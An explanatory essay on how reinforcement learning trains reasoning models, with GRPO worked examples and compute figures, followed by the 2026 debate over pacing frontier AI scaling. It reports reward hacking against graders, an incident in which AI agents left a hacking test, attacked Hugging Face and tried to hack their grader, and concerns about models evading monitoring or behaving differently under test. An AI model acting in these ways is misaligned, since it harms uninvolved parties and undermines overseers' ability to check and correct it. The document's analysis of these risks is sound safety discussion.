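# Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and the case for understanding it before scaling further

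## How a reinforcement-learning run trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers make one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, which produces the base model. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI drew wide attention to the method in 2024 with its o1 model, and the other leading developers soon adopted it.

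Reinforcement-learning runs have grown quickly, and the people who direct them do not claim to understand everything they produce. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as mostly the product of one straightforward optimisation step, repeated many times with an enormous amount of computation. He adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. He also doubts that any lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The optimisation step is simple enough to work through by hand, and the dispute over whether the next, larger run should wait is about what happens when it is repeated.

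### One training step

RL needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its methods, started with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), including much mathematics and code. Before RL, this model answered about 15.6% of questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that such a model can generate plausible candidate solutions, and that RL can then find the good ones and make them more frequent.

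Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model produces several rollouts, which are complete attempts at the problem. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has just computed. One rollout adds the eight primes correctly and puts 77 in a box at the end. Another might leave out the 2 and get 75. A short program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the known answer, giving a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else.

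A reward of 1 means little on its own, because on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. The update needs to know how much better than usual a rollout did, a quantity that RL researchers call the advantage. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its idea of "usual" from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the reward. DeepSeek used a cheaper algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the other rollouts on the same problem provide the comparison:

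advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the eight rewards is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. For each attempt, the training software calculates which small change to every weight in the network would make that attempt's tokens more probable. It multiplies these changes by the attempt's advantage, which makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. It then adds up the changes from all the attempts, adjusts the weights very slightly, and repeats the process with new problems.

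To train R1-Zero, the purest example of the method, DeepSeek drew 32 problems at each step, had the model attempt each one 16 times, and updated the model on the resulting 512 rollouts. The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 tokens after that.

Every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage. If the model makes a mistake, notices it, corrects it and finishes with the right answer, the update makes all three steps before the answer more likely. Over millions of rollouts, the reinforcement of mistakes mostly cancels out, because mistakes appear more often in rollouts that end in wrong answers. As Lambert describes it, the algorithm raises the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. Because the update depends only on this correlation, it reinforces a habit that raises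 the score for a bad reason as much as one that raises it for a good reason. This is how a model learns reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend).

### Why the difficulty of the tasks matters

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. Eight right answers teach it nothing either. Between those extremes the formula gives very different weights to success and failure:

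| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of all advantages, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When one attempt succeeds and seven fail, training pushes the model strongly toward the successful one, so a rare good idea or a fluke can quickly spread through the model's behaviour. The total push is greatest when the model solves the problem about half the time.

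Training on hard problems wastes most of the compute spent on them. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 rollouts will contain no success about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from those long chains of thought. DeepSeek faced this problem when it built tasks for a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). From a large batch of machine-generated tasks, it kept only those that the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

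The industry analysts Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL for its Qwen 3 model. Each pair had to be as challenging as possible while still within the model's ability. Finding such pairs takes many trial runs and a lot of filtering, so even this small data set required a lot of compute.

The right difficulty also changes during the run. When DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on a standard set of math problems, accuracy on the easier levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the course of training. Problems that are useful early in training stop being useful later. *Frontier Learning* (2026) tests a method that keeps choosing problems at the edge of what the model can currently solve. In 200-step runs on Sokoban (a box-pushing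 puzzle), Countdown (a number game) and decimal arithmetic, the method took about as long as the methods it was compared with. In other experiments it took longer because the model reasoned at greater length on harder problems, but the extra time did not account for its better scores. These are toy tasks, far removed from a frontier run, but the arithmetic in the table applies to runs of any size.

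DeepSeek has since changed the formula. For V3.2 it subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. This gives problems of middling difficulty more relative weight. A group with one right answer in eight has about two-thirds of the total weight of a half-solved group with the division, but only 44% without it.

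### What the clipping and KL terms do

Two further terms limit how far the model moves. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers produce a large batch and use it for several updates. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, one per update. By the sixteenth update, the model has been updated fifteen times since it generated the rollouts, and behaviour that was unusual for the old model may already be common in the new one.

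GRPO, like PPO before it, keeps track of this with a ratio *r*: the probability that the current model gives to a piece of text, divided by the probability that the older model gave it when writing it. With *A* for the advantage, training maximises

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ) − β × KL

The clip function limits how far one lucky batch can move the model by keeping the ratio between two bounds. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses an ε of 0.2 in its explanation, which sets the bounds at 0.8 and 1.2. For a right answer with an advantage of +1.73, the first term grows as the model makes that answer more probable, until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the term reaches 2.08. Raising the probability further brings no gain. For a wrong answer, lowering the probability brings no further gain once the ratio falls to 0.8.

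Researchers choose the clip range by experiment. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first RL stage of R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero. This lets a token's probability rise elevenfold before the clip applies, and it sets no lower limit, because a ratio can't fall below zero. DeepSeek found that a lower ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

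KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the current model and a frozen reference copy give the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference. In older training on human preferences, the penalty more or less kept the trained model close to its base model. In R1-Zero the penalty was weak (β was 0.001), and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model. The term therefore slowed the drift from one stretch of training to the next but did not limit the total drift. For V3.2, DeepSeek reports that a weak KL penalty or none at all can give better results in some domains, including mathematics. This term therefore can't be relied on to keep a heavily trained model close to its base model.

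Larger runs have needed more repairs of this kind. V3.2, like its predecessors, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them sometimes picked different sub-networks for the same text, which could destabilise the run. DeepSeek now records the choice made during generation and enforces it during training. It also discards failed rollouts that differ too much from what the current model would write. Engineers found these fixes by watching runs go wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model, reports that theory for post-training (everything after pretraining), and for RL in particular, is less developed, so the developers run each stage several times to find settings that work.

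### Why the score usually covers only the outcome

DeepSeek scored R1-Zero on whether its final answer was right and whether it had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers, with equal weight on each. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

The plainest reason to score only the final answer is that an answer is easier to check than an argument. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it had no good way to tell whether they were correct. A developer could train a neural network to grade each step, but DeepSeek's researchers had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long runs, and retraining the grader would have taken more compute and complicated the rest of the process. Unfinished work is also hard to score because a model that reflects on what it has written may contradict its earlier claims, so a grader can't infer much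 from the early steps about how the attempt will end. The researchers also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. OpenAI leaves the chain of thought unscored for a different reason, which is to keep it useful for monitoring.

Developers put some pressure on the reasoning itself, even when they leave its content alone. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The network that graded R1's harmlessness also took the reasoning as input along with the answer. V3.2 training includes a penalty for length.

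A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check computes. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 26,000 mathematics problems with known answers, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The programming problems came from competition websites that do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then threw out the cases that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known incorrect solutions.

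These checks vary a lot in quality. A model is unlikely to guess a boxed number correctly, but if it guesses on a question with four options, it gets the reward a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Tests for code fall between these two in reliability. Patel and AJ observe that relying heavily on them trains a model to pass tests, which overlaps with writing good code but is a different skill.

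### From RLSlow to DeepSeek-R1

Rewarding a language model for right answers predates reasoning models. Lambert traces the idea through projects of 2022 and 2023, such as STaR (the "self-taught reasoner") and TRICE, to Tülu 3, where he and his colleagues coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The early attempts either did not scale or improved mathematics while weakening the model's other abilities. Lambert also points to evidence that the method only became practical with the leading models of about 2024. This fits the arithmetic above, since training has no successes to reinforce if the base model never answers correctly.

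Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023, results from a research project named RLSlow first gave OpenAI confidence that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. He writes that he and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in the idea that machines could become smarter than them within their lifetimes. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but hid the chain of thought from users and did not publish the training recipe.

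DeepSeek described one such run in January 2025. It made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. Its rollouts grew longer, and it increasingly interrupted itself with the word "wait" to reconsider, though DeepSeek didn't directly reward either behavior. "Wait" was rare early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

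DeepSeek qualifies that last result by noting that the pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of these habits before RL began. The run certainly made the habits common, but it is much harder to say whether RL created them.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to read and poor at ordinary conversation, so DeepSeek took a longer route to R1:

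1. It fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. Fine-tuning here means more training by imitation. The AIME score of this version was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's.
2. It ran RL on reasoning tasks, which brought the score up to 74.0%.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of problems, kept the correct answers, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work.
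4. It ran RL again for 1,700 steps on a mixture of tasks, this time with neural networks that grade helpfulness and harmlessness.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero. The additional training stages improved its general answers much more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares such answers in a way meant to reflect human preference, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. DeepSeek used the preference graders only in the last 400 steps because it had found that longer training against them led to reward hacking.

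### From mathematics problems to tasks with tools

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. By the end of 2025, RL training had expanded to include tool use and software engineering. In a rollout with tools, the model reasons, issues a command, receives the output, and repeats these steps until it submits a result. Developers call the task, tools, rules and scoring program together an environment.

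*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes about 85,000 such tasks. Some 50,000 involve searching the web, 25,000 repairing software and 6,000 solving problems by running code. For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected bug reports and their fixes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A separate AI agent rebuilt each project so that it would run. DeepSeek kept a rebuilt project only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing test. The model then gets the bug report and succeeds if its own fix passes the tests.

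An AI agent generated nearly all of the remaining 4,417 tasks. To make one, it fills a small database with information from the internet, writes tools for querying it, and proposes a task together with two programs, one that solves the task and one that verifies a solution. It then repeatedly makes the task harder and updates both programs to match. In one example, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and keep to a second-day budget that depends on the price of that day's hotel. An itinerary that meets every condition takes a long search to find but is quick to check. On a sample of 50 such tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model scored 12%, and the best closed model that DeepSeek tried scored 62%.

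For general questions and part of the search tasks, where a fixed program cannot judge the response, DeepSeek has a language model grade it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Patel and AJ, analysts writing about closed companies, report that OpenAI did the same for Deep Research, its research assistant, and that AI companies hire people with doctorates to write the rubrics. OpenAI's own account may differ. Grading with rubrics makes it possible to use RL on essays and strategy. It also brings back the weakness that led DeepSeek to avoid neural graders for R1-Zero, which is that the trained model may learn to get high scores from the grading network without giving better answers.

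Environments are hard to build well. According to Patel and AJ, they must respond quickly, survive crashes, save their progress, and keep the model from overloading or escaping the machine, while thousands of rollouts run in parallel. Most environments run on ordinary processors, so the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model can sit idle while a test finishes. A task that involves operating a computer may last several hours and take hundreds of actions. In the simplest setup, the model receives a single numerical reward at the end, which the update spreads over all of those actions.

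### How large the runs are

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures on compute. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The whole R1 effort, including data preparation and the later stages, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining the base model took 2.664 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1-Zero's run therefore used about 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and the full R1 effort used about 5.5%.

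DeepSeek's post-training budget has grown quickly relative to its pretraining cost. The original V3, released in December 2024, used 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training, about 0.2% of the pretraining cost. That figure understates the compute involved, because some of V3's reasoning skill came from the R1 series. A year later, DeepSeek put the post-training budget of V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It reported that performance had kept improving as the RL budget grew, and guessed that a larger budget would help further. DeepSeek did not give the V3.2 budget in GPU-hours, and post-training covers more than RL, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

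*The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* relays the best-known figure from a closed developer, a remark by OpenAI staff during a livestream that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1. xAI described a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in July 2025. A tenfold increase in RL adds little to total training compute only while RL is a small share of it. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.8%, one tenfold increase brings RL to 38% of pretraining compute, and a second brings it to nearly four times pretraining compute. Patel and AJ believed in June 2025 that most labs still used far less compute for RL than for pretraining, which would have left room for perhaps one tenfold increase before RL used the larger share.

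How much training compute should go to RL is still an open question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a scaling law to many small training runs and found that the best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Rewards changed little near the optimum, so a developer could miss the best share by some distance without losing much reward. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is also about a thousand times as large as the largest model in that range.

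GPU-hours are a rough measure because RL uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. *Thomson* (2026), one of the year's few stage-by-stage disclosures, describes a pair of models made by training existing ones further. It follows the European Union's guidelines for reporting compute, which multiply the number of chips, the hours, the peak speed of a chip, and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. For the smaller model, the measured fraction was about 85% during continued pretraining, 35% in the first RL stage and 56% in the second, with wide margins on both RL figures. An hour of RL may therefore represent only about half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining. Another 32 GPUs were reserved throughout each RL stage for the model that graded answers, and were counted separately. Thomson does not come from a leading lab, and its total for the larger model, 4.6 × 10²³ operations,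 is modest.

For open models, the length of a run is sometimes public too. Lambert reports that the last RL run for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. That is close to 150,000 GPU-hours, about as many as the whole of R1 took.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many GPU-hours or operations went into RL for their frontier models, what share of the total that was, how many steps the run took, how many and what kinds of environments it used, or which algorithm updated the model's weights. Patel and AJ expect the closed labs to use private variants of PPO, but that is an inference. Pachocki presumably knows OpenAI's numbers, but his essay mentions only "a hard-to-imagine amount of compute".

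## The case for understanding before a larger run

Pachocki has seen OpenAI's unpublished figures, and he argues for caution. He published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Based on internal results that he does not describe, he expects progress to continue at its current pace into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

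### Pachocki's argument

Set out as premises, his case about large training runs looks like this:

1. Developers grow AI by repeated optimisation more than they design it.
2. Their large training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise them.
3. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a trained model generalises, and nobody seems likely to have one soon.
4. As models become more capable, the results become harder to interpret.
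5. Developers should therefore scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows.

Pachocki compares the study of trained networks to neuroscience. Researchers can pick out small mechanisms inside a network, but they have no description of the whole that a person could fully understand.

Published results support the second premise, though mostly with harmless examples such as R1-Zero's tendency to write "wait". Pachocki writes that OpenAI's researchers make testable predictions and still get surprised. He doesn't list the surprises, so outsiders can't judge how large they have been.

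The argument depends mostly on the third premise. As models improve, people use them in situations less and less like training, and nobody can be sure which lessons will carry over. Pachocki's example is the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a hacking test. The agents kept to the boundary against manipulating people to get access, but did other things that were plainly out of scope. One lesson from training held in the new situation while another failed, and OpenAI had no theory it could have used to predict which would hold.

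He gives two reasons for the fourth premise. Current algorithms improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, so test scores give a skewed picture of a model's overall capability. A model's mix of abilities also differs from a person's. It can exceed human level in enough areas to be very useful or very dangerous while remaining weak in others, and its overall capability gets harder to judge with each area in which it exceeds human level.

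A developer without a theory can still run tests, so a reader could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Pachocki agrees that testing is the fallback, and argues that while the theory is missing, the ability to check alignment techniques by experiment matters even more than the techniques themselves. (He describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards.) But OpenAI has mainly checked by reading the chain of thought, and its evaluations indicate that it can rely on this less and less. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become the limit on general progress.

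Pachocki wants developers to go no faster than they can check what they have made, and he thinks their checks are getting weaker while their models get stronger. He isn't asking them to stop until somebody produces a theory, so his position is more moderate than "understand first, then scale" and easier to defend, but it is also vaguer. He doesn't give a date, a size of run or a level of confidence below which a developer should wait. He wants governments to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, and he writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed".

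OpenAI is directing its research toward automated AI research because Pachocki believes that a lab can't stay at the frontier any other way. But he writes that greatly accelerating the field in the short term may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively. According to a companion OpenAI post, reported by Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, so the research is far from fully automated. Most of the experiments are presumably small, but OpenAI is producing results faster while its chief scientist finds them harder to interpret.

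### Three meanings of "understanding"

People who want more understanding before the next run can want different things, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run illustrates. Before the run, DeepSeek might have wanted to forecast how far the model's AIME score would climb. Afterwards, the company might have wanted to explain the model's internals, including what had changed among its billions of weights to make it interrupt itself and reconsider. And before giving the model tools and a network connection, the company would have wanted to anticipate how a system trained to produce correct boxed answers would behave when given an ambiguous instruction, or when it came across a password by accident.

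A developer can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. Even with a perfect forecast of the score, a developer would not know whether the model will reach it through good habits or bad ones. An account of the internals would help researchers anticipate behaviour, because they might find a tendency before the model acted on it, but only if the account covered the relevant part of the network. People often anticipate each other's behaviour quite well without knowing any neuroscience.

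Pachocki believes he can already forecast capability, at least roughly. OpenAI has built its strategy since about 2017 on consistent returns to scaling, and he expects the next few years to bring jumps as large as the last ones or larger. But he says the field lacks the means to anticipate how models will behave. That gap is alarming partly because he is confident that capability will keep growing. He wants models that act reasonably in unfamiliar or hostile situations, and that keep human values whether or not they believe a person is supervising them. He treats a network's internals mainly as a source of warning signals, and hopes to train monitors that read its activity directly as well as its written reasoning.

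### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Pachocki had already signed a public statement on the subject. On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*). They included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with several of his co-founders.

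*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace people's ability to "understand or control" the resulting systems. It says society may need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier development together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

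They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the letter for CNN as a call for the government to slow development, which goes further than the text. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter and would go further, attributes its wide support partly to the fact that it doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. A person could sign it while doubting that it was time to slow down.

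The signatories' personal comments show how much they disagree despite endorsing the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes that people must coordinate to slow it down to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights several less alarmed signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

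The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies, some of them very senior, want the option of slowing down, but it only weakly supports Pachocki's more specific argument. The signatories do not mention reinforcement learning or a theory of generalisation, and "understand or control" could refer to any of the three kinds of understanding, or to none of them if control were enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested the same day that the industry might have to pace development so that society could strengthen its defences against the new capabilities. He was more concerned there with the world outside the lab than with how the model works.

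### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had long wanted to understand AI better without slowing it down. He thought the forces behind AI progress were too powerful to stop, and wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." The essay was a plea for interpretability research to explain, in time, what happens inside models. He seems to have had few doubts about the trend. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* introduces him as expecting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

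By September 2026, Amodei had come to want AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

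He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, which makes them worth studying. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

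The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei would use the time for: interpretability, alignment, testing, and what he calls "operational excellence". The last item distinguishes his case from Pachocki's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei attributes similar but less severe incidents at his own company partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. With more time, engineers could presumably find and remove more of those environments without any theory of generalisation. Infobae reports that Amodei also admits developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. He therefore wants time both for careful engineering that developers already know how to do and for explaining the models' internals, which they mostly can't do yet.

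Amodei's plan has three steps. The first, to which Anthropic has committed, is to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can inspect training processes as well as finished models. The evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic's own reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei concedes "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which would need government help with competition law. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, though Infobae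 reports that he considers it barely possible.

In the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the technology could be built safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, with individual states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from liability for harm.

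The proposals rest on Amodei's view that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and believes that people can make the risk very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

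Pachocki's third premise makes the complaint harder to dismiss. More time and care should remove most of the dangerous failures if they come from carelessness. But if they come from models generalising in ways that nobody can anticipate, a developer could follow every known procedure and still encounter them. The Hugging Face incident fits both explanations, because a better-sealed test environment would have contained the agents but would not have changed what they were inclined to do.

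Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection doesn't weaken the reasons for slowing down, but it matters for Pachocki's conclusion, because someone has to judge whether there is enough "confidence in safety", and a company with a valuable model waiting has a motive to feel confident early. Pachocki and Amodei both want outsiders to check, and Amodei's turn to legislation in November partly answers the objection.

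### From a missing theory to a reason to wait

The lack of a theory doesn't by itself justify waiting, because many useful technologies came before the theories that explained them. Surgeons adopted ether in the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how general anaesthetics work. Bayer had sold aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained its main action in 1971. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people, but each accident was local and visible, and engineers had decades to learn from them.

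Those conditions made up for the lack of a theory, so the argument for slowing down needs the premise that AI does not meet them. Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the trials are independent, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million uses could still produce 10,000 failures. If each failure costs a little money and teaches the engineers something, the developer can release the model and repair it as problems appear, but if a single failure could do permanent damage, 3,000 clean trials are nowhere near enough. The bound also assumes that later uses resemble the trials, so it doesn't cover situations that the tests left out or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

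Given the arithmetic, there are two ways to complete the argument. One is to claim that some failures would be irreversible. Gao's comment on the letter implies this, and Pachocki's concern that humans should remain in control of the future suggests it too, since people who had lost control might be unable to correct the mistake. Amodei's botnet is a less extreme case. It could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a catastrophe, but countries have recovered from natural disasters on that scale. He expects the possible damage to keep growing as models improve without the necessary guardrails. So far, the case for irreversible harm is extrapolated from incidents that did little lasting damage.

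The other is to claim that tests would miss the failures that matter. Pachocki argues that models increasingly work in settings unlike their training and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Amodei's 2025 essay made the related point that training might produce a tendency to deceive people, and that a deceptive model is hard to catch. He acknowledged at the time that nobody had seen solid evidence of this in truly real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents did try to hack their grader, which is at least evidence that a model can interfere with the test meant to measure it. But OpenAI detected and contained those agents, and although this took several days, it was soon enough to limit the damage.

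The speed of AI development strengthens both claims, because even a reversible failure is dangerous if the next model arrives before anyone has understood the last one. The engineers who learned from exploding boilers had much longer between designs. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a wise old tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, fears that new models will raise the stakes every couple of weeks while the margin for error shrinks.

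Even if these premises hold, the argument supports a slower pace better than it supports waiting for a theory. Pachocki doubts that anyone can develop a theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI, and he notes that the main advances in alignment and monitoring so far have come out of general progress. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals on the grounds that researchers could learn too little from weak models. If they are right, a developer that refused to train a larger model until it had a full theory might be waiting for something it could only get by training that model. It could avoid this problem by slowing down to study its existing models instead, provided they fail in the same ways as their successors.

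## The case for continuing to scale

Although Pachocki argues for caution, he also gives two of the best arguments for training larger models soon, one about defence against other people's AI and the other about how people learn what large models do. Executives, politicians and a few researchers add arguments about competition, lost benefits, and whether larger runs will change as much as people fear. Some of these arguments apply to any delay, and some only to a delay by one developer while its rivals continue.

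### Defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. An agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator intended. AI might also help people engineer pathogens. He wants powerful, aligned models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

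The need for strong models is clearest in stopping rogue agents. A human security team can take days to investigate a break-in, while hundreds of agents can try new attacks every minute. Only another AI could keep up, and one much weaker than the attackers would presumably miss some attacks. If careful developers stop scaling, a less careful developer may soon have the strongest model.

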